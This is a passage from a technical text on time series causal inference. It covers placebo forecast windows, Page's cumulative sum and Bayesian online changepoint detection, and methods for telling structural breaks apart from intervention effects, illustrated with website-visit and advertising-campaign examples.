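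The test's theory rules out random walks, so it does not cover the visits in a local level model, although an analyst could apply the test to a model of the daily changes in visits. The test also relies on a large sample, and long horizons leave very few separate forecasts to average.

### How many independent windows a record contains

A record of $T$ days with $m$ days of training leaves $T-m$ days for placebo forecasts. The number of windows of length $H$ that fit without overlapping is

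$$\left\lfloor \frac{T-m}{H} \right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 365 days of record, 180 of training and a 180-day horizon, 185 days remain and the answer is one.

The analyst could start a 180-day window on any of six successive days, but the six windows share nearly all their shocks. In the running example, the final errors of the first and last windows have a correlation of 0.97. The next table shows how the number of possible windows changes with the horizon. Its last column gives the number of independent windows that would measure the mean squared error equally well if the errors follow a pure random walk.

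| Horizon (days) | Possible origins | Non-overlapping windows | Value of all windows together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 185 | 185 | 185 |
| 7 | 179 | 26 | 38 |
| 30 | 156 | 6 | 8 |
| 90 | 96 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 180 | 6 | 1 | 1.02 |

Overlapping windows are worth using at short horizons because they add some information about the size of the errors. At 180 days they add almost nothing, and an analyst who treats six of them as six independent successes greatly overstates the evidence.

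A single placebo window gives a very imprecise estimate of forecast error. If the placebo error on day 180 is 1.0 and the forecast is unbiased, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the standard deviation of such errors runs from 0.45 to about 32. A single window is also a weak test of coverage. Suppose the stated 95 per cent intervals really cover 62 per cent of outcomes, as they did on day 180 after the level noise tripled. The outcome in a single window would still fall inside its interval 62 per cent of the time. The analyst would need seven independent windows before the chance of every outcome falling inside its interval dropped below 5 per cent. With 180 days of training, that takes 1,440 days of data, or almost four years.

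A shorter record can still yield a well-measured curve for the first few weeks. Beyond that, the analyst must use the model to extend the curve, so the result depends on whether the model assumes a level that wanders or one that returns to a mean.

### Placebo checks in published methods

Cho avoids the shortage of windows by forecasting only one period ahead. For each of the last few periods before the intervention, for instance as many as the study has afterwards, the analyst refits the model to the data before that period and then forecasts it. In Cho's study of handgun purchases around *District of Columbia v. Heller*, the 2008 Supreme Court ruling that struck down Washington's handgun ban, segmented regression detected an effect in 58 to 67 per cent of placebo periods, while Gaussian process regression detected none.

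The check therefore exposed a badly misleading method, but Cho says it can falsify the stability assumption but not confirm it, because one period ahead is the easiest horizon to forecast. Refitting before each period also lets the model absorb a disturbance soon after it begins. The running example's drift break barely shows in one-step errors, yet a forecast made just before the break would be off by 3.6 after 180 days.

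*Interrupted Time Series Analysis Of Count Data With Nuisance Interruptions* proposes using a placebo date for a different purpose, to check whether people reacted before the intervention. The analyst places this date before the true intervention and estimates the effect between the two dates. If the estimate is consistent with zero, people probably did not react in advance. A non-zero estimate is ambiguous because either anticipation or a break just before the intervention could produce it.

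The same study, which estimates how Texas's 2021 abortion ban affected recorded pregnancies, also uses placebo forecasts to combine 98 candidate models. It weights the models according to how well the resulting mixture predicts later pre-ban observations from earlier ones. This is a good use of placebo forecasts, but the errors used to choose the weights understate the error to expect from the chosen mixture. Measuring that error requires a later pre-ban window that played no part in the choice. The Texas record has 27 two-month periods before the ban and 12 after it, so holding out even one 12-period window to match the post-ban period leaves only 15 for training.

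Brodersen and colleagues suggest using a placebo date to plan a study. The analyst runs the model from a past date, and the width of the resulting interval shows how large an effect would need to be for the study to detect it. In the running example, the average effect over 180 days has a standard deviation of 0.78, so an estimate must exceed about 1.5 to lie outside the 95 per cent interval. A true effect of that size would be missed half the time. For an 80 per cent chance of detection, the true effect would have to be about 2.2.

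These thresholds rely on the model's own interval. If placebo errors are 50% larger than the model implies, the smallest detectable effect is also 50% larger.

### What a clean record leaves open

Passing placebo tests, however many, gives no direct evidence about whether a break will follow the real intervention, but past data can still help estimate how often breaks happen. If breaks arrive independently at a constant rate, four breaks in ten years suggest an 18 per cent chance of at least one during a 180-day campaign, with a 95 per cent interval from about 5 to 40 per cent. The placebo windows that contain those breaks also show how much error they caused. An analyst can use both figures to widen the real forecast's intervals.

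The reply is much weaker when the record is short. One year without a break is compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with a rate as high as three breaks a year, which would give a 77 per cent chance of at least one during the campaign. Ten years without a break lower the upper limit on that chance to 14 per cent. Both calculations assume that the analyst would have noticed every break that mattered.

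Placebo tests also assume the intervention date is like any other date, which is often false. For example, a city might send extra police to a district after burglaries have risen, and whatever caused the rise may still be changing. Placebo dates that follow similar rises give a fairer comparison, but there will be fewer of them.

The rate of breaks can also vary over time. To test whether forecast breakdowns are predictable, Giacomini and Rossi regress surprise losses on information available when the forecast was made. For forecasts of US inflation based on unemployment, they found that past inflation volatility and changes in the Federal Reserve's behaviour helped to predict the losses a year ahead. The year-ahead forecasts broke down between 1979 and 1987, when Paul Volcker chaired the Federal Reserve, but not afterwards under Alan Greenspan. Placebo forecasts drawn only from the later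 period would not have shown how badly the same model had done a few years before.

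## Detecting a break as new data arrive

Analysts can also watch for breaks day by day in untreated series, which are the target before an intervention such as a campaign and the controls throughout the study. An alarm on the target before the campaign gives analysts time to refit the model or postpone the launch. An alarm on a control during the campaign means the forecast may depend on a relationship that has changed. An alarm on the target during the campaign could reflect either a break or the campaign's effect.

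### False alarms and delay

A fixed-sample test at the 5 per cent level, repeated every day on fresh data, would raise a false alarm about every 20 days. Monitoring therefore needs error measures that account for time. *CHASM* (2026), a paper on online changepoint detection, defines two such measures, the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed and the expected delay between a break and its detection. The false-alarm rate is roughly one divided by the first measure. Raising the alarm threshold makes false alarms rarer but lengthens the delay.

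### Page's cumulative sum

E. S. Page's rule of 1954 adds up small deviations that would look harmless one at a time. The analyst first standardises each observation by subtracting its expected value and dividing by its standard deviation, which gives $z_t$. Starting from $C_0 = 0$, the rule for an upward shift is

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + z_t - k), \qquad \text{alarm if } C_t > h.$$

The allowance $k$ is half the size, in standard deviations, of the shift the analyst most wants to detect. Subtracting it lowers the sum on ordinary days, and resetting the sum to zero whenever it turns negative prevents a long quiet period from pushing it so low that it hides a later shift.

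Suppose visits to a control website average 1,000 a day, with independent daily noise of 50, and the mean rises by 50 on day 6. The analyst sets $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$.

| Day | Visits | $z_t$ | $C_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,020 | +0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 960 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 1,055 | +1.1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 985 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 5 | 1,010 | +0.2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1,075 | +1.5 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 1,030 | +0.6 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 1,095 | +1.9 | 2.5 |
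| 9 | 1,020 | +0.4 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 1,070 | +1.4 | 3.3 |
| 11 | 1,005 | +0.1 | 2.9 |
| 12 | 1,080 | +1.6 | 4.0 |
| 13 | 1,040 | +0.8 | 4.3 |
| 14 | 1,085 | +1.7 | 5.5 (alarm) |

No single day falls outside the usual 95 per cent range, but the sum crosses the threshold on the ninth day of the shift. The sum was last zero on day 5, so the analyst would date the break to day 6.

The next table shows how the threshold affects this example. Its last column treats false alarms as arriving at a constant rate.

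| Threshold $h$ | Average days to a false alarm | Average days to detect a shift of one s.d. | Two s.d. | Chance of a false alarm in 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120 | 6.4 | 2.7 | 78% |
| 4 | 340 | 8.4 | 3.3 | 41% |
| 5 | 930 | 10.4 | 4.0 | 18% |
| 6 | 2,600 | 12.4 | 4.7 | 7% |

Raising the threshold by one unit makes false alarms almost three times as rare but delays detection of the smaller shift by two days. Keeping a second sum for downward deviations, as in the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, lets the analyst catch falls as well as rises but roughly halves the time to a false alarm. Watching ten independent controls instead of one divides that time by ten.

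No rule does much better than Page's if the analyst knows the distributions before and after the break. The statistician Gary Lorden proved this in 1971, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of his work. He judged a rule by its worst-case delay, meaning its longest expected delay over all break dates and earlier histories. Among rules that average at least $\gamma$ observations before a false alarm, Page's has close to the shortest worst-case delay when $\gamma$ is large. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) reports that George Moustakides proved in 1986 that Page's rule is exactly the best by this measure. Another rule, Shiryaev-Roberts, has a shorter average delay than Page's when the break comes long after monitoring began.

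### A cumulative sum for volatility

A volatility break leaves the average of $z_t$ at zero, so the sum above is poorly suited to finding one. The general version of Page's rule, which appears in *Average Run Length to False Alarm*, considers every possible break date. For each date, it compares the likelihood of the data with a break then and with no break at all. The alarm sounds when the largest of these ratios is high enough. For a change in the mean of one standard deviation, the logarithm of the ratio grows by $z_t - 0.5$ a day, which is the sum in the table. If the variance of the errors is instead multiplied by $r$, it grows by

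$$\tfrac12\left[\left(1-\tfrac1r\right)z_t^2 - \ln r\right].$$

For the tripled level noise in the running example, $r$ is 4.6 and the daily addition is $0.39z_t^2 - 0.76$, so any error larger than 1.4 standard deviations, in either direction, raises the sum. The analyst again resets the sum to zero whenever it would turn negative. With a threshold of 5, the average delay is about a week. Knoth's *Statistical Process Control* (2024), an R package, calculates the average time to an alarm for sums that monitor the mean or the variance.

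Outliers distort this sum, as they do the fixed-sample variance tests. One record that is six standard deviations too high by mistake adds 13.3 to this sum and 5.5 to the sum for the mean. Either increase is enough for an alarm, so an analyst should check the latest records before concluding that a break has occurred.

### Bayesian online changepoint detection

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, calculate a probability for every possible date of the last break, whereas Page's rule gives only an alarm. They use the run length, the number of observations since that break. The hazard rate $H$ is the prior probability that the current run ends at any given observation. If a break is equally likely at every observation and breaks come on average $\lambda$ observations apart, $H = 1/\lambda$. A smaller $\lambda$ makes the detector more sensitive (*Bayesian Online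 Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts*, 2022).

Let $w_r$ be yesterday's probability that the run length was $r$. When a new observation arrives, the analyst takes these steps:

1. For each $r$, calculate $\pi_r$, the probability density of the new value given only the last $r$ observations and the prior.
2. Give the longer run, $r+1$, the weight $w_r\,\pi_r\,(1-H)$.
3. Give a run length of zero the weight $H\sum_r w_r\,\pi_r$.
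4. Divide all the weights by their total, so that they sum to one.
5. Update each run's estimate of the mean or variance, and start the new run from the prior.

This example uses the same 14 days of visits, with $\lambda = 250$, a well-established old mean of 1,000, and a prior for the new mean centred on 1,000 with a standard deviation of 100. The 1,085 visits on day 14 are 3.2 times as likely under a run that began on day 6 as under the old run. This observation raises the probability of a break somewhere in the 14 days from 17 to 38 per cent, and day 6 is the most likely date. With $\lambda = 50$ the probability would be about 75 per cent, so after nine days at the new level the conclusion still depends heavily on how common the analyst expected breaks to be.

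To decide when to raise an alarm, the analyst can sum the probabilities of all short runs, for example those under 15 days, and raise one when the total passes a chosen level. The alarm should not use the probability that the run length is exactly zero, because with a constant hazard, steps 2 to 4 make that probability equal $H$ every day, whatever the data. The chosen level does not directly set the false-alarm rate, but the analyst can measure that rate by running the detector on simulated series without breaks.

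The forecast for the next day averages the forecasts from all the run lengths, weighted by their probabilities. On day 14 the old run implies 1,000 visits and the possible new runs imply about 1,050 on average, so the combined forecast is 1,019. The forecast therefore starts to adjust before the analyst is sure of a break. Its interval widens because the two levels differ and a new run has few observations. For a counterfactual forecast, the analyst would stop updating the weights at the forecast origin. Over a long horizon the forecast should allow for new breaks, because with $\lambda = 250$ the current run has only a 49 per cent chance of lasting another 180 days.

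An analyst can look for volatility breaks by giving each run an unknown variance instead of an unknown mean. Adams and MacKay did this for daily returns on the Dow Jones index from July 1972 to June 1975. They fixed the mean return at zero, put a gamma prior on the inverse of the variance, and set $\lambda$ to 250. The method then stores only a count and a sum of squared returns for each run. They plotted the results beside events such as the 1973 oil embargo, but did not measure detection delays or false alarms. They also looked for location shifts in 4,050 well-drilling measurements, whose mean jumps between layers of rock.

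Both examples treat the observations within a run as independent, so for a series with a wandering level the analyst should again use the one-step errors.

### When the predictor absorbs the shift

A predictor that learns from recent data also learns from the shift, which delays detection when one-step errors are monitored. Nikseresht (2026), in *Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling*, calculates how long this delay is for electricity demand. Forecast errors there have long memory, meaning that the correlation between errors fades very slowly as the gap between them grows. A memory parameter $d$ between 0 and 0.5 measures how slowly it fades. The detector monitors the innovations, the parts of each day's error that earlier errors do not predict, and its threshold guarantees an average of at least five years before a false alarm.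 The table gives the theoretical delays in days.

| Memory parameter $d$ | Shift of one innovation s.d. | Shift of two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no long memory) | 16 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 67 | 8 |
| 0.3 | 350 | 14 |

In simulations the average delays were 5 to 55 per cent longer than the theory gives.

Without long memory, the whole shift appears in every later innovation. With $d = 0.3$, the predictor adjusts its next forecast for part of the shift, as it would for any persistent error. The share of the shift left in the innovation falls to 70 per cent on the second day, about 38 per cent after ten days and 19 per cent after 100, so each day adds less evidence of a break than the one before.

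The smaller errors that slow detection also cost less. If a share $\psi_j$ of a shift $\delta$ remains after $j$ days, and $\varsigma^2$ is the variance of the innovations, then

$$\text{evidence that day} = \frac{\delta^2\psi_j^2}{2\varsigma^2}, \qquad \text{excess squared error that day} = \delta^2\psi_j^2.$$

The evidence for a break grows in proportion to the excess squared error. The alarm comes when the evidence reaches about 7.5, the natural logarithm of the number of days in five years, and the excess squared error is then about 15 innovation variances. Without long memory, a shift of one standard deviation adds one variance a day and sets off the alarm after 16 days, while a shift twice as large adds four a day and sets it off after four days. With $d = 0.3$, the excess error takes 350 days to reach the same total.

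This reassurance applies only to forecasts updated every day. A counterfactual forecast made before the shift does not adjust to it. If the forecast missed a shift of one standard deviation for 350 days, its excess squared error would total 350 innovation variances.

Ignoring the memory does not solve the problem, because persistent errors then look like breaks. In Nikseresht's simulations with $d = 0.3$ and a threshold meant to guarantee 200 days before a false alarm, a detector that ignored memory raised one after 75 days on average. The memory-aware detector averaged at least 1,813 days at every setting.

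When run on electricity demand data from PJM, the grid operator for much of the US Mid-Atlantic, the detector raised an alarm on 5 April 2020 and dated the pandemic's fall in demand to 9 March. The alarms hardly improved the forecasts, which had already moved most of the way to the new level of demand.

The same calculation, with the same five-year threshold, shows which breaks an analyst could detect in the running example. The filter absorbs a location shift within days, so the total evidence reaches the threshold of 7.5 only if the shift is at least 3.6 times the standard deviation of the one-step errors. The shift of 1.8 is 11 times that standard deviation, so an analyst would detect it on the first day. The tripled level noise would take about 8 days to detect. The drift break of 0.02 a day would take about 375 days, more than twice the length of the 180-day campaign whose forecast it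 would bias.

### How detectors perform on real series

Real series rarely satisfy the assumptions behind these delays. In *An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms*, van den Burg and Williams (2020) compared 14 methods, including one that never reports a break, on 37 real series from economics, public policy and other fields. Five people marked the abrupt changes in each series without seeing its name, dates or values. A reported break counted as correct if it fell within five observations of a marked change. Each method's F1 score, which is at most 1, combines precision (the share of reported breaks that are correct) with recall (the share of marked changes that the method finds).

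At default settings, no method did significantly better than never reporting a break. Part of the reason is that the scoring counts the first observation of every series as a break that every method has found. On a series with one real break, a method that reports nothing therefore has perfect precision, a recall of one half and an F1 of 0.67. But many methods also raised a large number of false alarms.

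*Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla* (Besbes, Mierzwinski and colleagues, 2026) used the same scoring on 174 series of software speed measurements that 11 Mozilla engineers had labelled. It tested several detectors that process data in order, including Page's cumulative sum and a variant called Page-Hinkley. The table gives F1 scores, with van den Burg and Williams's results for single-variable series in the first two columns.

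| Detector | General series, default | General series, tuned | Mozilla, default | Mozilla, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reports a break | 0.645 | 0.645 | 0.407 | 0.407 |
| Bayesian online detection | 0.662 | 0.886 | 0.633 | 0.671 |
| Binary segmentation (uses the whole series) | 0.698 | 0.873 | 0.675 | 0.699 |
| Cumulative sum | – | – | 0.220 | 0.313 |
| Page-Hinkley | – | – | 0.291 | 0.387 |

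The tuned scores are not directly comparable. Van den Burg and Williams chose the best settings separately for each series, using the correct answers, which an analyst would not have. When Besbes and colleagues chose one setting for all the series, tuning helped Bayesian online detection much less.

Even after tuning, the cumulative sum scored worse than never reporting a break, but the scoring puts it at a disadvantage. Besbes and colleagues let the Bayesian method date a break earlier than the day of detection, whereas the cumulative sum's break date is the day of its alarm. In the example of website visits, the alarm on day 14 for a break on day 6 would count as both a false alarm and a missed break. Neither benchmark measures detection delay directly.

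Mozilla's existing method beat every online detector, with an F1 of 0.706. It compares 12 to 24 measurements before a software change with 12 after it, and reports only very large differences. Its precision was 99 per cent, but it found only 58 per cent of the marked changes, and it cannot report a change until the later measurements arrive.

Costa, Tucci and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis*, tested 12 methods on labelled series from three other software companies. Tuning each method to each series raised the average F1 score from 0.70 to 0.90. Series length was the strongest predictor of the methods' accuracy, followed by autocorrelation. An analyst with no labelled breaks can tune a detector by adding artificial breaks, large enough to harm the forecast, to the pre-intervention data and measuring detection delays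 and false alarms.

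## Telling a break from an effect after the intervention

The gap between the recorded series and the forecast combines the effect with forecast error, and a break adds to that error. Let $\phi_t$ be the effect on day $t$, $b_t$ the amount by which a break has moved the untreated series, and $u_t$ the ordinary forecast error that would have occurred without a break. Then

$$y_t - \hat{y}_t = \phi_t + b_t + u_t.$$

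The treated series alone cannot separate the effect $\phi_t$ from the break $b_t$. Suppose an advertiser's campaign starts on the day a rival website closes, and visits to the advertiser's site rise by 200 a day. The series would look the same whether the campaign or the closure caused the whole increase.

| Day | Forecast | Recorded visits | Untreated visits if the campaign works | Untreated visits if the closure explains the gap |
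|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,204 | 1,004 | 1,204 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,189 | 989 | 1,189 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,212 | 1,012 | 1,212 |

The recorded visits are the same in both worlds.

A volatility break creates the same problem. In the running example, if the effect follows a random walk whose daily steps have a standard deviation of 0.283, and the steps of the untreated level keep theirs of 0.1, the variances add to 0.09. The recorded series then behaves the same as if the campaign had no effect and the level noise had tripled to 0.3.

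Better statistical inference does not distinguish a break from an effect. Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu (2020), in *Practical and robust t-test based inference for synthetic control and related methods*, assume that the relationship between the treated series and the controls stays the same over time. They divide the pre-intervention record into blocks and leave out each block in turn when fitting the model. They then subtract the average gap in the omitted block from the average gap after the intervention, which removes any constant error in the forecast. But a location shift of 200 visits on the launch date adds 200 to the estimate from every block. The width of their confidence interval depends on how much those estimates differ, so the interval moves by 200 visits without getting wider.

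*Interrupted Time Series Analysis Of Count Data With Nuisance Interruptions* covers only disturbances that begin before the intervention, because its method cannot separate the effect of a disturbance that begins at the same time from the effect of the intervention. *Testing the Validity of the Single Interrupted Time Series Design* argues that studies of a single series are much more vulnerable to such confounding than researchers often acknowledge. It illustrates this with data from the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment, in which the state offered public health insurance by lottery.

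### Assumptions about the effect

Assumptions about how the effect behaves can help an analyst tell it from a break. Assumptions about timing are often the easiest to defend. An advertisement that nobody has seen cannot raise visits, so a gap that opens a week before the launch has another cause. A gap that opens suddenly on day 40, with no change in the advertising, is more likely to come from a break than from the advertising.

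Another common assumption is that the effect changes smoothly. This assumption is most useful for detecting a volatility break, which makes the one-step errors more variable. The analyst keeps running the old filter during the campaign and tracks the variance of its errors. In the running example, an effect that grows by 0.02 a day raises the mean squared one-step error by about 4 per cent, whereas tripling the level noise makes it 4.6 times as large. If the effect is smooth, a large rise indicates a volatility break, and the stated interval for the effect is too narrow.

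Smoothness does not help to distinguish a drift break from a growing effect, because both can produce the same gradual path. In *A robust regression approach to synthetic control with interference*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate a smooth path for each series after the intervention, which removes most of the daily noise. Halving the estimation error takes a period four times as long if the analyst knows the mathematical form of the path, and can take one eight times as long if the analyst assumes only a modest degree of smoothness. The estimated path still combines the effect with movements that would have occurred without the intervention, and He and colleagues need data on other units to separate them.

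An intervention that also raises volatility violates the assumption. Brodersen and colleagues simulated a campaign by multiplying the whole series by $1+e$, which also multiplied every random shock. A 10 per cent effect raises the variance of the shocks by 21 per cent. An effect that doubles visits quadruples the variance, which is nearly as big a rise as tripling the level noise produces. Modelling the logarithm of visits solves this particular problem, because multiplying by a constant then becomes adding a constant.

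Taking logarithms does not help when the effect is irregular. If an advertiser buys many advertisements on some days and few on others, the one-step forecast errors become more variable even though the untreated process has not changed. An analyst who assumed a smooth effect would wrongly report a volatility break. Sometimes the change in volatility is the effect under study, as when a central bank stops holding its currency within a narrow band.

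### An advertising campaign with a randomised benchmark

Other evidence has to come from outside the treated series. Brodersen and colleagues' advertising study shows how much such evidence can add, because a randomised experiment supplied a benchmark. The experimenters ranked 190 American market areas by offline sales, paired areas with similar sales, and randomly chose one area in each pair to receive the ads. Brodersen and colleagues summed the 95 treated areas into one series and analysed it as if no experiment had taken place.

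| Analysis | Controls | Extra clicks | Lift | 95% interval for lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised comparison | Untreated areas | 84,700 | About 21% | 19% to 22% |
| Forecast for treated areas | Clicks in untreated areas | 88,400 | 22% | 13% to 30% |
| Forecast for treated areas | Searches for industry keywords | 85,900 | 21% | 12% to 30% |
| Forecast for untreated areas | Searches for industry keywords | – | 2% | −6% to 10% |

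Random assignment makes a nationwide break equally likely to affect both groups, so the break does not bias the comparison between them. The forecasts agreed closely with that comparison, which is good evidence that no large break distorted the forecasts.

The agreement is weaker evidence of how accurate such forecasts usually are. The forecast based on industry searches was within about 0.3 percentage points of the benchmark, although its interval implies a typical error of 4.6 points. If the interval was right, an error that small would occur only about one time in 20, so either luck contributed or the interval was too wide.

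Most analysts have no randomised benchmark and have to rely on indirect checks.

### Relationships among the controls

CRAN's guide requires the controls' relationship to the target to be stable. The analyst can't check this once the intervention starts, but can still check whether the controls' relationships to one another have changed. One way is to fit a model to pre-intervention data that predicts each control from the others, then look for a break in the prediction errors during the intervention.

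If the controls pass this check, a large break is unlikely to have affected only some of them. The check cannot detect a break in the target alone, and it can miss a break that affects all the controls equally. For example, if a change in a search engine's rankings cuts visits to every control website by 10 per cent but does not affect the target, the controls still predict one another well. The forecast for the target falls by up to 10 per cent, and the analyst infers an effect that did not occur.

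A failure shows that at least one control has changed relative to the others. The analyst can re-estimate the effect without that control. If the estimate barely moves, the change had little influence on the result.

### Each control as an outcome

The analyst can also test whether the intervention affected a control by treating that control as the outcome. *Interrupted Time Series Analysis Of Count Data With Nuisance Interruptions* recommends this for every covariate. The forecast of the control should use the control's past values and, if possible, other series that the intervention could not have affected.

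A control that passes the check may still have been affected by the intervention, by any amount the interval allows, and that may be enough to matter. Suppose a campaign raises visits to a control website by 50 a day and the control's coefficient is 0.8. The forecast for the target is then 40 visits a day too high, and the estimated effect is 40 too low. If the check has an interval of 100 visits either side, it will probably miss the rise in the control.

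A control may fail because the campaign affected it, because it had a break of its own, or because the whole market slumped. The control makes the forecast worse in the first two cases but better in a slump, so automatically dropping every control that fails would remove some of the most useful ones. The analyst needs evidence from outside the data to decide which explanation is right.

### Untreated units with a pretended intervention

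Placebo dates test the forecasting method in earlier periods. An analyst can also test it in the same weeks as the campaign, when a break would distort the estimated effect, by pretending that an untreated unit received the intervention on the real launch date. Brodersen and colleagues did this by forecasting clicks in the areas without ads, and estimated a lift of 2 per cent, with an interval from −6 to 10 per cent.

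Given this pass, a shared break is unlikely to explain the whole 21 per cent lift in the treated areas, but a smaller shared break could still explain part of it. Subtracting the 2 per cent leaves 19 per cent. If the errors in the two forecasts were independent, the interval for that difference would run from about 7 to 31 per cent. The forecasts probably missed the same shocks, because they used the same kind of controls, and this would make the interval narrower. This check cannot detect a break confined to the treated areas.

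With many untreated units, the analyst can rank the treated unit's gap against theirs. Suppose one of 21 units is treated, and the intervention was equally likely to be applied to any of them. If it had no effect, the treated unit has a 1 in 21 chance of showing the largest gap. Chernozhukov and colleagues note that random assignment is implausible in most studies of this type, so the ranking is usually only a rough guide.

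A failure can mean either a shared break or a spillover. In 1994, after a terrorist attack on a Jewish centre in Buenos Aires, the police guarded certain city blocks. Celli and colleagues point out that the guards may have pushed car thieves into neighbouring blocks or deterred them there too. A change in theft in the neighbouring blocks could therefore come from the policy itself.

The location of the failures sometimes helps to tell a break from an effect. In November 2016, Beijing issued a pollution alert for its core urban area. A study by He and colleagues found significant falls in fine-particle pollution at three of the 14 suburban monitoring stations outside that area. All three were to the south, and the wind was mostly from the north, which suggests a spillover. However, the estimated falls at these stations, of 147 to 214 micrograms per cubic metre, were larger than any significant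 fall inside the alert area, which weakens the evidence. A few other suburban stations had significant increases.

The analyst can also estimate the effect twice, once with controls and once from the target's own past. Celli and colleagues show that a forecast from the target's past does not need unaffected units but depends entirely on the target's stability over time. A break shared by the target and the controls mainly biases the estimate without controls, while a spillover from the intervention onto the controls biases only the estimate that uses them. If the two estimates agree closely, that is evidence against both problems, although the forecast without controls is often too imprecise for this to be a strong test.

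### Outcomes the intervention should not affect

Industry-wide controls cannot reveal an event that affects only one company. In the advertising study, clicks rose sharply in both the treated and untreated areas in the second week before the campaign, but the model based on industry searches did not predict the rise. Brodersen and colleagues concluded that its cause was specific to the advertiser. A similar event during the campaign would have looked like an effect of the advertising.

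Tracking another outcome for the same company might reveal such an event. For example, product ads should have little effect on visits to the advertiser's careers page, but news coverage of the company could raise visits to both that page and the main site.

A pass is evidence only against breaks that would have changed this second outcome. The test would miss a price cut that brought many more shoppers to the site but no more job applicants. The analyst can check whether the two outcomes usually moved together during past disturbances. A failure means either that something else happened to the company during the campaign or that the ads had a wider effect than the analyst assumed. It does not show how much to subtract from the main estimate, because the same event can affect the two outcomes by different amounts.

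### What happens when the intervention ends

A location shift or a drift break lasts, so it should leave a gap between the observed series and the forecast after the campaign ends. In Brodersen and colleagues' study, the effect peaked after about three weeks, and the series returned to the forecast within about a week of the campaign's end. This is strong evidence against a large lasting break. A temporary disturbance could still explain the result if it began and ended with the ads. That coincidence would be unlikely if the campaign dates were chosen at random, but not if the advertiser timed the campaign to match a busy season.

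The return to the forecast could also hide a smaller break. In the running example, the 95 per cent interval for a forecast seven weeks ahead extends about 1.4 either side, or 14 times a typical daily shock to the level. Ordinary movements of the level could therefore cancel a location shift of about 1.4.

If the effect fades quickly, the fall in visits when the ads stop gives a second, more precise estimate of it. This estimate barely depends on the original forecast, because a level that drifts far over seven weeks moves much less in a few days.

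If the series does not return to the forecast after the ads stop, the analyst cannot tell from the gap alone whether a break occurred or the ads had a lasting effect, since people who discovered the website through an ad may keep visiting it. The check also cannot be used for many laws and reforms, because they stay in force throughout the study.

### Stable exposure to shared shocks

Studies with many untreated units often use a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of those units. The analyst chooses weights that make the average follow the treated unit closely before the intervention. The usual justification is a factor model, in which unit $i$'s untreated outcome is

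$$\tilde{y}_{i,t} = \lambda_i^{\top} f_t + \varepsilon_{i,t}.$$

The factors $f_t$ are shocks that many units share, such as a recession, and the loadings $\lambda_i$ measure each unit's exposure to them. If unit 1 is the treated unit and $w_i$ are the weights on the others, the forecast error is

$$\tilde{y}_{1,t} - \sum_{i\geq 2} w_i\,\tilde{y}_{i,t} = \Big(\lambda_1 - \sum_{i\geq 2} w_i\lambda_i\Big)^{\top} f_t + \Big(\varepsilon_{1,t} - \sum_{i\geq 2} w_i\,\varepsilon_{i,t}\Big).$$

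The forecast has no systematic error if the weighted loadings of the controls sum to the treated unit's loading. For example, a treated area with a loading of 1.2 matches an equal mix of two areas with loadings of 0.9 and 1.5. If the treated area's loading then falls to 1.0 for an unrelated reason, and the factor is at 1,000 visits, the forecast is 200 visits too high. This coefficient break looks exactly like the effect of a campaign that drove visitors away.

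He and colleagues describe two kinds of change in the loadings that their method allows for. The loadings may all change by the same linear transformation, which with a single factor means that they all change in the same proportion. If all three loadings in the example rise by half, to 1.8, 1.35 and 2.25, the equal mix still matches the treated area. The loadings may also fluctuate randomly after the intervention, if the fluctuations average zero and are unrelated to the factors. These fluctuations make the estimate for a single day less accurate but largely cancel in the average over a long period. Any other lasting change leaves a term that the analyst cannot separate from the effect without further assumptions.

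Their method can also work when some controls are contaminated. It estimates the loadings from pre-intervention data, then fits the relationship between those loadings and each unit's change in average outcome, while limiting the influence of units that fit poorly. In the version for a small number of units, more than half must be unaffected. With 17 units and one factor, that means at least nine. The method classifies a poorly fitting control as a spillover, but an unrelated break in that control would look the same. Either way, that control has little influence on the estimate for the treated unit. The method still counts a break in the treated unit as part of the effect.

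Even when loadings are stable, a synthetic control can mislead if its loadings differ from the treated unit's. *Synthetic Control under Out-of-Span Common Shocks* (2026) describes how a close pre-intervention fit can hide such a difference. For example, a country's economy might grow by 1 per cent a year on its own and by another 1 per cent because the oil price is rising steadily. A synthetic control that grows by 2 per cent a year and has no exposure to oil would match it perfectly. If the oil price then started to fall at the same rate, the country would stop growing while the synthetic control still grew by 2 per cent. The gap would widen by about two percentage points a year, although the intervention had no effect and neither loading changed.

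The paper applies this argument to sanctions on Iran. Standard synthetic controls imply that the sanctions cut output per person by 12 per cent in 2012–15 and by 8 per cent afterwards, but those estimates include the effect of any hidden difference in exposure. The paper also shows that the bias is at most the systematic part of the pre-intervention misfit multiplied by a measure of how unusual the later shocks are compared with the earlier ones. A very small misfit can therefore lead to a large bias when a shock that barely varied before the intervention becomes important afterwards.

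### Treating the intervention as a break

Bai and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference Using Factor Models*, define the effect itself as a structural break. They estimate the factors from untreated units, then regress the treated series on those factors separately before and after the intervention. Without covariates, the systematic effect on day $t$ is

$$\tau_t^* = \big(\lambda^{\text{after}} - \lambda^{\text{before}}\big)^{\top} f_t.$$

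If the loadings have not changed, there is no systematic effect, so a formal test for a break in the loadings is also a test for an effect. This does not solve the identification problem, because under the model the whole change in loadings counts as an effect of the intervention, including any change that would have happened without it.

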